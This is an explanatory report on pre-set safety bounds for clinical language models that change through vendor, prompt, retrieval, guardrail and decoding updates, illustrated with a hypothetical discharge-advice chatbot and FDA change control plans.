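# Safety limits set in advance for clinical language models that are updated

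## What is a safety bound for a clinical language model, and what counts as an update?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Hospitals and software companies use such models to draft clinical notes, summarise records and answer patients' messages. These products change after a hospital installs them. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, list the causes: vendor updates, edits to the model's instructions, updates to the database it searches, changes in its connection to the hospital's record system, and shifts in clinical practice. They warn that a model a hospital validated in January may behave differently later in the year.

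A safety bound is a limit on a measured quantity, such as the share of emergencies that a model misses. The people responsible for the product set the limit before they test a new version. If the new version, called the candidate, stays within the limit, it may replace the version in use, called the incumbent.

### A discharge assistant and its parts

Suppose a hospital offers discharged patients a chat program for use at home. It answers questions about wounds, tablets and diet, and tells patients when to seek emergency care. This assistant is hypothetical, but Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, note that patients recovering from spinal surgery increasingly turn to chatbots when their surgeon is unavailable. A software company makes the assistant and buys its language model from another firm. The model now in use is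 version A, and its proposed replacement is version B.

Five parts of the product shape what the patient reads. The largest is the foundation model, the general-purpose model that the outside firm supplies. Suppose the supplier replaces it with a more reassuring one, and nobody at the hospital or the software company changes anything. A patient writes that her calf is swollen and sore six days after a knee replacement, which can mean a blood clot. Version A, with the old model, tells her to see a doctor today, while Version B, with the new one, suggests rest and a raised leg and mentions clots in its last line. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of a regulator's paper, outside models may also influence what a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output, and the product's maker may have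 little access to information about the model.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before every patient's message. If patients complain that the answers are too long, the maker might add a line asking for fewer than 80 words, and the model might then leave out the list of warning signs at the end. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reported a somewhat similar pattern in a comparison of models on respiratory questions, where Grok 4.1 gave the shortest answers and also had lower rates of complete warning-sign recognition. That was a difference between models, and the study does not establish that brevity caused the omissions.

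Many clinical products also search a library of documents and paste the relevant passages into the model's input. The system in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* gives the model the passages closest to the user's question and a prompt that includes guidance on CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia. Editing the library or the prompt can change the clinical answer without any change to the model. In the discharge assistant, the surgical department might replace its wound leaflet with a new edition that tells patients to call at 38.5°C instead of 38.0°C. The new figure may well be right, but the replacement counts as an update because it changes the advice to every patient whose temperature is between the two thresholds.

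Guardrails are separate filters that check patients' messages or the model's replies and block some of them. If the maker adds a filter that blocks questions about drug doses, a patient who has just taken a double dose of a blood thinner may get a refusal instead of the emergency number she needs.

A maker can also change the decoding settings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these settings govern how the program chooses among them. It nearly always takes the most probable piece at a low "temperature" and varies more at a higher one. A maker who raises the temperature to make the assistant sound less mechanical may find that the same message about chest pain draws "call an ambulance" nine times and "ring your doctor in the morning" the tenth. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of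 AI in clinical chemistry, counts both the prompt and these settings as part of the workflow that a laboratory validates.

An update is any change to any of these parts that can alter an answer. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a similarly wide view. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes such devices as evolving through changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and other components. The paper has no legal force, and FDA describes it on its web page as for discussion only, neither draft nor final guidance.

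A definition this wide does not require repeating a full clinical test after every punctuation fix, which would be impractical. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, on AI-generated dietary advice, allows partial revalidation, but only where a change is isolated and cannot alter the clinical decision logic. The 80-word instruction would fail that condition, though it probably looked like a matter of style to whoever wrote it.

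### Who makes the change

The maker of the assistant controls only some of its updates. When the maker rewrites its own prompt, it knows what changed and when, and it can hold the change back until testing is done. When the supplier announces a new foundation model, the maker knows the date but perhaps little about what changed, and it can test first only if the supplier keeps the old version running. When the supplier changes something without notice, the maker can find out only from the assistant's answers, and it may not notice the change.

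In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see without corresponding public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety filter qualifies even if the underlying model stays the same. They also describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available to customers while ten documented releases replaced one another under that name over nineteen months. These updates were not silent in the strict sense, because DeepSeek recorded them in public notes, but a product that called that name would have moved from model to model with no action by its maker. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because it reduces variation within one version but does not keep that version in place.

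Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model suppliers. Five documented an identifier that ties a customer to one fixed version, and two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation. One rater did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. The survey covers only what suppliers show publicly, so a hospital with a good contract may know more.

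A safety bound can stop the maker's own updates, and it can stop someone else's announced update if the old version remains available. An unannounced update is already reaching patients by the time anyone measures it, so the bound can only trigger an alarm.

### The five parts of a bound

A usable safety bound specifies the quantity measured, the cases, the scoring method, the limit and the action to take on failure. "Accuracy must remain high" leaves these open, so two honest people could apply it to version B and reach opposite verdicts. The figures below for the discharge assistant are made up.

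| Part | What "accuracy must remain high" leaves open | The same wish as a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Accuracy of the facts, or of the advice? | Share of emergencies in which the reply does not send the patient to emergency care |
| Cases | Which messages, from which patients? | 600 messages describing an emergency, out of reach of everyone who develops or selects the candidate |
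| Scoring method | Who judges, and by what rule? | Two emergency physicians, unaware which version wrote the reply, mark whether it plainly tells the patient to go now; a third settles disagreements |
| Limit | How high is high? | At most 6 failures in 600 (1%) |
| Action on failure | What happens if it is not high? | Version A stays in use, and any repaired candidate faces new cases |

The most important choice is which quantity to limit, because overall accuracy can hide the failures that hurt people. If one message in fifty describes an emergency, an assistant that misses every emergency and handles everything else correctly is 98% accurate. The bound in the table limits under-escalation, which means failing to send patients to urgent care when they need it. An assistant that sent every patient to hospital would meet that bound with no failures, so the maker also needs a bound on over-escalation,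 which means sending patients who do not need to go. That second bound might be at most 60 in 600 messages about ordinary recovery. The FDA's paper discusses both concerns for tools that escalate care, as Arnold & Porter report.

A change in the scoring method is easy to overlook and can make two results impossible to compare. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against Australian clinical policy, changed the scoring of some questions in two of its early releases, in part by converting them to forced choices. A score from the first release is therefore not comparable with one from the third, even for the same model. If another language model does the marking, its version is also part of the scoring method. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, all five changes of judge version shifted the severity of the marks by more than chance would explain. Marking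 essays is very different from marking discharge advice, but in either setting, a judge that became stricter between the tests of version A and version B would spoil the comparison.

A version whose true failure rate is somewhat above 1% could easily produce only six failures in 600 test cases. Whoever writes the bound therefore has to calculate the limit and the number of cases together.

The first four parts of the table have little effect without the last. The guiding principles in FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written jointly with the Canadian and British regulators, include mechanisms to revert or stop a change that fails its performance criteria. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* adds that a monitoring plan should specify who is responsible as well as the action. "Version A stays in use" is possible only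 if version A still exists, and vendors retire old models, as Patil and colleagues point out. The discharge assistant therefore needs a further fallback, even if it is only to switch the program off and give patients the ward's telephone number.

### Absolute limits and margins

The 1% limit is absolute, meaning it does not depend on how well the current version performs. The alternative is a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance from a comparison version that the maker will accept. The two can give different results. Suppose the current version, A, misses 0.4% of emergencies and a new version, B, misses 0.9%. Version B is within the absolute limit, but it would fail a margin of 0.3 percentage points because it misses 0.5 points more than version A. If version A missed 3.0% and version B 2.9%, version B would be within the margin, but both versions would exceed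 the absolute limit.

A margin used alone also lets a model get slowly worse through a series of approved updates, which statisticians call bio-creep. If each new version may be 0.3 percentage points worse than the one before, a rate that starts at 0.4% can rise to 0.7%, 1.0% and then 1.3%, with every step inside the margin. An absolute limit stops this, and so does comparing every candidate with the original version instead of the latest one.

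Developers of conventional medical AI already combine absolute requirements with comparisons to the previous version. Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP is authorised together with a medical device and lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it keeps to the plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated Fibresolve had to meet the same endpoints for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, and its performance in patient subgroups had to be non-inferior to that of the prior version.

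### Why the limit comes before the result

Suppose version B fails 9 of the 600 emergency cases, and its maker has already told customers that it is coming. Someone notices that two of the nine messages were ambiguous, and the team drops them. Someone else argues that "contact the hospital straight away" is close enough to "go to emergency care", so the team stops counting another failure. Version B now has six failures and passes. Each argument might be sound, but nobody looked for ambiguous messages among the cases version B got right, and nobody would have looked for any if it had failed only five. In this way, even a team acting in good faith ends up fitting the limit to the result.

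Patil and colleagues say that before testing a model for fairness, a health system should set the largest acceptable gap in performance between groups of patients. The FDA's discussion paper also mentions periodic retesting against prespecified thresholds, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that loose acceptance rules let through updates that don't improve the model, though it comes from conventional prediction models, not language models. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores better on the validation data, then checked the accepted updates on data locked away from the start. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the model they replaced.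 These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, but only 0% to 4% when it exceeded two points.

Sunaryono's alternative is a gate whose settings are fixed in advance. It selects an update on one part of the data and tests it on another. It then resamples the cases thousands of times to estimate how much the gain might vary by chance, and accepts the update only if a pessimistic estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. Under this gate, the share of false improvements fell to 1.7% or less. The work is a single-author preprint, and it counts a tie as a false improvement, which raises the figures for the common rule. It also studies a slightly different mistake from moving a limit, which is choosing the best of several candidates and then judging the winner on the same data. The comparison is still useful because in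 both cases the results that shaped a decision are then used to justify it.

A limit set in advance can turn out to be badly chosen. The test may expose a kind of harm that nobody thought of, or the 1% limit may be too strict for any available model to meet. In the first case, the hospital can still reject a candidate that passed, because a bound is a minimum condition. In the second, the maker can revise the limit for later candidates and record its reasons, but version B is still judged by the limit in force when its test began.

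### When the patients change instead

Results can get worse without any change to the model. Suppose the orthopaedic ward starts sending hip patients home after one day instead of three. More of them now write to the assistant in the first 48 hours, when bleeding and confusion are more common, and the share of missed emergencies rises although all five parts of the product are unchanged. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad distinguish local changes like this, in patients, methods or workflow, from vendor updates, because the two may need different monitoring and revalidation.

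To tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the patients and the clinic, the hospital changes one and keeps the other fixed. Running versions A and B on the same 600 cases, with the same scoring, isolates the effect of the model, apart from the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Running version A on last year's messages and on this year's isolates the effect of the patients and the clinic. This requires that version A has not changed in the meantime, so an unannounced update would invalidate the comparison.

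Medical knowledge also changes. In October 2026, *AusClinBench* corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline and rescored the stored replies without rerunning any model. A reply that was right under the old answer could become wrong even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

The fixed cases can also become outdated. Messages from patients who went home on the third day are a poor test of how the model handles patients who go home on the first, so version B could pass the bound and still be untested on the people now using it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* addresses this by treating a new site or a materially different population as a reason for a separate check. For the discharge assistant, that would mean collecting new emergency cases from the early-discharge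 patients and testing version A on them, even if version B is never released.

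## How much does a model's behaviour change between versions?

The most direct way to measure the effect of an update is to put the same questions to the old and new releases. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) put 2,665 medical questions in Swedish to models including two releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from July and October 2024. The total score rose from 69.7% in the July release to 75.2% in the October one, but the score on emergency medicine questions fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, and on general medicine from 96.0% to 93.1%.

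The whole gain came from 1,000 translated yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, where the score rose from 33.1% to 50.3%. Moëll and colleagues call this the least reliable part of their test. The translation is imperfect, and so many of the correct answers are "yes" that a model that tends to answer "yes" scores well. On the other 1,665 questions, the October release got about 25 fewer right than the July release. A buyer who looked only at the total score would have approved an update that made 43 errors on 464 emergency questions, up from 25 with the old release.

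Each of those falls is a little over twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. (The paper calls its error margins 95% margins, but their size matches one standard error, which is about half as wide.) Moëll and colleagues also marked any answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the new errors may be formatting mistakes rather than medical ones.

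Newer studies report smaller or more favourable changes. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared successive versions of two models on the 600 written questions of China's 2024 medical licensing examination. DeepSeek's R1 answered 552 correctly and its successor, V3.2, answered 546. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered 523 correctly with version 4o and 536 with version 5.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two clinicians also rated the wrong answers for risk to patients. The share rated high-risk changed little, from 65% to 59% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 66% for ChatGPT.

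In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) selected "GPT-4" from ChatGPT's menu in June 2023 and again in December 2024, and asked it the same 191 practice questions for the British licensing test. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with answer options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. They could not say why, because OpenAI changes the model behind that name without disclosing it publicly. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of language models in mental health care, Zhang (2026) raises the same problem for anyone who pools studies of "GPT-4", because the name covered several models that behaved differently.

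Improvement can also be uneven across topics. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compared successive models in each subspecialty. ChatGPT-4o's subspecialty scores predicted ChatGPT-5's very well (R² = 0.91), but the first Gemini's scores barely predicted Gemini 2.5's (R² = 0.002). A hospital therefore can't assume that an updated model will do well on the same topics as the version it replaces.

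Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June release had stopped writing out its working and called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the test numbers were prime. Measured change also depends on how the output is scored. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June release put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs ran, compared with 52% in March.

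On US medical licensing questions, accuracy fell modestly, from 86.6% to 82.4% for GPT-4 and by 0.8 points for GPT-3.5. Yet 12.2% of GPT-4's answers and 27.9% of GPT-3.5's were different in June. These models are long out of date, but any comparison of averages can hide changes in individual answers.

### Negative flips

Suppose the maker of the discharge assistant tests versions A and B on 1,000 patients' messages and marks every reply right or wrong. The counts below are invented.

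| | Version B right | Version B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Version A wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises only from 90.0% to 90.5% between version A and version B, but 85 patients would have got a reply of different quality. Version B gets 40 messages wrong that version A answered correctly (negative flips) and 45 right that version A got wrong (positive flips). The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts.

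The negative flip rate is defined in two ways. Suppose the old model got 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new model gets 40 of those 900 wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. Others divide by all cases, which gives 4.0%. The gap widens as the old model's accuracy falls, so a limit on the negative flip rate has to include a definition of the denominator.

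Published totals often leave the flips unknown. DeepSeek's fall from 552 to 546 is compatible with six changed verdicts, all for the worse. It is equally compatible with 102, if V3.2 repaired all 48 of R1's errors and made 54 new ones. Baskaran and colleagues don't print their flips, but the statistical test they used depends on nothing else, and for the questions with options its p-value of 0.027 fits 16 answers gained and 5 lost, if they used the exact form of the test. (For the questions without options they report p = 1.00, which cannot be right for a net gain of 26.)

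In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) compared HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model made by further training the general model Qwen2.5-7B, with the original. On multiple-choice questions from eleven domains, the two models chose different answers in 11.0% of cases. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, with 5.0% of answers changing from wrong to right (positive flips) and 3.6% from right to wrong (negative flips). The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. They tested the medical model without the written reasoning it normally produces, so the figures show how much its choices changed, not how well it performs in ordinary use.

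Even a clear improvement brings negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Sheng and Lu studied five pairs of successive small models in which average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming tasks, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also used the new model's confidence to predict flips on a large multiple-choice test. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, this worked fairly well, with a score of 0.82 to 0.85 where 0.5 is guessing. In use, nobody knows which questions the old model answered correctly, and across all questions the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. None of the tests were medical, but the results suggest that flips will be hard to find without test cases that have known answers.

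Changes to other parts of a product cause flips too. *MedSkill-E$^{2}$* (2026) describes rewriting the instruction files that a medical AI agent consults. For one model, the rewrite repaired 39 tasks and broke 4. In screening clinical studies for eligibility, it repaired one and broke three, and all three failed because the agent no longer opened the file containing the relevant rule. A reviewer can find such a fault by reading the negative flips one by one, but not from the net loss of two.

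A negative flip can matter even if a positive one balances it, because staff learn where a tool is weak and check it there, and an update can move the errors to a topic they have stopped checking. If staff checks made no difference, versions A and B that each missed six emergencies in 600 would harm the same number of patients, even if the twelve messages were all different. Negative flips also differ in severity. Forty mistakes about diet are a nuisance, while one missed blood clot may be fatal, so a maker who limits negative flips should count those on emergencies separately.

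### Run-to-run variation

A model's answer to the same question can change even when nobody has updated the model. This is partly because the model chooses words with some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because a service processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the outcome when two words are almost equally likely. The rate at which an unchanged model gives different answers to the same input is called the noise floor, and a difference between versions is evidence of an update only if it exceeds that floor.

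Random variation in a model's answers can be mistaken for negative flips. Suppose both versions answer a borderline question correctly 90% of the time. If the tester asks each version once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old version is right and the new one is wrong, which would be recorded as a negative flip. A hundred such questions would yield about nine negative flips even if the update changed nothing. Asking each question several times and comparing the rates of correct answers avoids most of these false flips but makes testing more expensive.

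Chen and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5's answers to opinion-survey questions differed between two runs of the same release. Two runs of the March release disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June release on 7.0%. The March and June releases gave different opinions on 27%, so most of that difference was change between releases. In *AusClinBench*, two identical runs of one model on Australian clinical policy matched on 276 of 284 answers, a disagreement of 2.8%.

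Few studies repeat their questions on the same day to measure how much a model's answers vary without an update. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes towards the guidelines and sometimes away from them. Without a same-day repeat, the comparison cannot show how many of those changes came from updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a wider group of studies and notes that none states the smallest change its method could have detected. In one of those studies, ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under an unchanged model name.

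The floor rises steeply with the length and freedom of the answer. Usama and Qadir ran two unchanged models again, changing only the size of the batches:

| What they compared | Share that differed on the second run |
|---|---|
| Letter chosen in a multiple-choice question | 0.7–1.0% |
| Final number in a maths problem | 4.0–6.8% |
| Substance of a short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat reply | 11.4–21.4% |

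The discharge assistant writes chat replies, so a floor taken from a multiple-choice study would be far too low for it. Its maker should measure the floor by running version A twice on the assistant's own test messages before comparing version A with version B.

### Declaring where an update will act

An update is normally meant to change some of a model's answers. If the maker trains version A further on new wound-care guidance, answers about wounds should change while those about blood thinners stay the same. A cap on the total number of changed answers would not help here, because a cap low enough to protect the blood-thinner answers might also prevent the improvement in wound care answers.

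Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare a region of inputs, *E*, before training begins, such as "questions about wounds". The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code computed from its text that would no longer match if anyone edited it. This stops the developer from redrawing the region after training to fit whatever changed. Leakage is the probability that the updated model's decision differs from the incumbent model's, given that the input lies outside *E*.

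They then measured how well ordinary updates stay inside such a region. For the medical update, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical examination questions and declared medical questions as the region. Out of every 1,000 test questions, about 184 were medical, and the update changed 41 of those answers. It also changed about 81 of the answers to the other 816, which covered law, science, news and other subjects. Only about a third of the changed answers were therefore in the declared region. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share was a quarter. Across the updates that taught a subject or a new rule, it ranged from about 7% to 36%.

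Accuracy figures did not reveal this. Outside the medical region, Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.1 points while 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong. Descriptions of an update's intended scope predicted which answers would change about as well as guessing. For the subject updates, a much better predictor was how close the incumbent had been to choosing another option. Near-ties changed in 50% to 60% of cases, and very confident choices in less than 0.5%.

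An update can teach a model something its trainers didn't intend. One update trained the model to classify science and technology news as business. Business was always option C in the training data, and more than four-fifths of the answers that changed on unrelated questions changed to C. Shuffling the options cut leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%, still about ten times the noise floor.

### A certificate that needs no marked answers

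The hospital can measure leakage without knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the two versions' decisions. It sends the same messages to both versions, sets aside those inside the declared region, and counts how often the decisions differ on the rest. The certificate states that at most a chosen share of decisions changed outside the region, with a chosen risk that this claim is wrong.

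If no decision changes across *t* messages, the upper limit on leakage is at most ln((*t* + 1)/α)/*t*, where α is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With α at 5%, 457 messages without a change bring the limit down to 2%. Any observed change raises the number of messages needed.

The formula also allows the hospital to check results as they come in and stop once there is enough evidence, which ordinary confidence limits do not. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary limit after every five messages and stopped at the first pass. This wrongly certified 33% of updates whose true leakage was exactly 2%, while their method wrongly certified 0.05%.

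None of the updates they trained in the standard way, by adjusting a small set of added weights, could earn a certificate even at 5%. Training more gently brought the medical update's leakage on Qwen down to 4.2%, still too close to 5% to certify, and left little of its benefit. What worked was anchoring. During training, the developer also shows the model unmarked questions in the format it will meet in use, and penalises it for departing from the incumbent's choices on them. The quantity that training minimises becomes

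loss = task loss + β × (average divergence from the incumbent on the anchor questions),

where a larger β holds the model closer to its old behaviour. With the strongest of the three values of β they tried, leakage of the medical update fell from 9.9% to 1.4% on Qwen and from 15.9% to 2.5% on Llama. Anchored updates then earned a 5% certificate after a few hundred to a few thousand messages, and the result held on questions that Usama and Qadir had kept aside until the end.

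Over all 6,277 medical questions, the anchored updates raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary update. Anchoring also requires access to the model's training, which the maker of the discharge assistant lacks if it rents the model from another firm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires the same access. It certifies a range of internal weights within which any update keeps a required performance. Counting leakage needs only the two versions' answers, so the maker could still do that with a rented model, provided the supplier keeps version A running.

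A certified update can still be harmful. The certificate does not measure whether changes inside the region are improvements, and it reports only an average. One update that inserted false facts leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen but rewrote about nine in ten answers in one group of related questions. The average could hide changed advice on emergencies, just as overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies. Usama and Qadir advise a separate declaration and certificate for each group that matters. Leakage also adds up across updates, as losses do when a non-inferiority margin is applied repeatedly. If each update is allowed 5%, the guarantee no longer limits total leakage after about twenty updates.

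### Why chat could not be certified

Usama and Qadir also tested open-ended conversation, using 2,000 opening messages that people had written to a chat assistant. A larger language model judged whether two replies had the same substance. The standard medical update changed 42.2% of replies on Qwen and 51.3% on Llama, and anchoring reduced this to 24.3% and 31.9%. But rerunning the unchanged models with different batches also changed 21.4% and 11.4% of replies. In a long reply, one different word early on alters everything after it. No version, including the unchanged models, could earn a certificate at 5% or even 10%. The exact figures are uncertain because nobody checked the judging model against human readers.

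The positive results cover a narrow range of conditions. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers), and most of the questions were multiple-choice and came from one collection, in one format. Each update had a single aim and used at most a few thousand examples. A supplier's new foundation model differs from its predecessor in far more ways, and its leakage might be larger or distributed differently. The work is a preprint, and many of its results come from one or two training runs.

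The discharge assistant's maker may be able to get around the chat problem by comparing decisions instead of wording. Two replies about a swollen calf can differ in every sentence and still both tell the patient to go to hospital now. Usama and Qadir suggest summarising replies as decisions but did not test this on chat. Their closest evidence is on refusals. On 720 unsafe requests, the medical update changed whether the model refused in only 1.4% to 2.1% of cases, against a floor of 0.3% to 1.0%. The maker would have to measure whether the choice between "go now" and "wait" is as steady, starting with two runs of version A.

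## What do regulators let a developer fix in advance?

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A product that changes every few months might need a new application each time. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the kind of plan Fibresolve's maker used. The discharge assistant's maker could seek authorisation for a PCCP before version B exists.

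FDA explained how to write these plans for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In August 2025 it replaced that guidance with an edition that calls for the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. These are recommendations, and a maker may propose another approach, but the plan itself binds the maker once FDA authorises it.

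### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 edition, FDA asked for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states whether changes will be automatic or manual, whether every site will get the same change, and how often changes are likely. For the discharge assistant, "Update the temperature at which patients should call, whenever the surgical guideline changes" is closer to what FDA wants than "Improve the answers about wounds," which would be too vague.

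For each change, the modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, measure performance and release the update. The maker names the statistical tests and acceptance criteria, and keeps the test cases away from its developers. If it plans to reuse test cases, FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about them. FDA also expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the slow decline that can occur when each version only has to perform within a set margin of the one before it.

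In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together. For example, an 80-word limit on replies and a filter that adds a standard disclaimer might each be harmless alone, but together they could leave too few words for the assistant's list of warning signs.

### Who chooses the number

One of FDA's hypothetical examples includes a safety limit. Intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the software detects) must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. FDA uses placeholders for the original sensitivity (*y*%) and the margin (*z*%), but a real plan should contain actual figures whenever possible. The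 maker proposes these figures and explains the clinical reasons for them, and FDA decides whether to accept the plan. If they can't agree, FDA may authorise the device without a plan.

The limit is hard to change after authorisation. If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A second test might be justified, for example, if a broken connection cut off some of version B's replies. Dropping ambiguous messages after seeing the result changes the test, and FDA generally requires a new application for a change to the plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

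### Which changes fit

FDA named three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. The maker can retrain the model on new data to improve its measured performance. It can extend the inputs the device accepts, such as images from a newer scanner. It can also adapt the device to a specific group of the patients it already serves.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. In FDA's intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, without losing sensitivity or raising more false alarms. The maker still needs a new application to claim that ability, because the plan contained no tests of prediction.

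This scheme is a poor fit for a new foundation model from an outside supplier. The guidance treats training as the manufacturer's job, and FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the training data and the parts of the model that will change. The discharge assistant's maker cannot describe them for a model that another firm hasn't released. It could describe the tests that any new model must pass, and FDA noted that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes, but the guidance does not make clear whether tests alone would be enough.

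Changes to the assistant's library look easier. A new fever threshold is specific, the maker can test it, and FDA has already authorised a plan with similar changes for a product called UpDoc.

### UpDoc

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the program calculates dose instructions from a treatment plan their clinician has set. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025 and authorised its PCCP. A 510(k) clearance means FDA found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

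Sources disagree about whether UpDoc is the first cleared device with a language model. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports the company's claim that UpDoc is the first cleared "agentic" platform with language models that patients talk to. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* concluded that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

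FDA's clearance documents do not resolve the disagreement. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" among the product's parts but does not contain the words "language model". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, suggests in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. Part of its evidence is a patent that describes such a design, but the patent does not prove that the cleared product uses it.

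The decision summary refers to six categories of planned change but lists five:

- adjustments to default values and definitions, such as the target glucose range, the maximum configurable dose or the symptoms that count as hypoglycaemia
- updates to the insulin products and their dosing ranges
- new dosing features, such as doses that depend on the carbohydrates in a meal
- changes to the interface, including Spanish and Mandarin
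- new ways to enter data, including voice commands

None of these is a change to a language model or its prompt. The discharge assistant also could not meet limits like UpDoc's. UpDoc must pass 100% of its automated software tests. Its dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

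A limit of zero errors suits software that follows fixed rules, because the developer can work out the right dose for any input and check that the software gives it. Usama and Qadir found that the substance of a chat reply can change between two runs of the same model, so a limit of zero doesn't suit chat replies. Even for a narrow task like turning a spoken glucose reading into a number, no test can show that a language model never makes a mistake. A model that got 3,000 readings right in a row could still have a true error rate of about one in a thousand.

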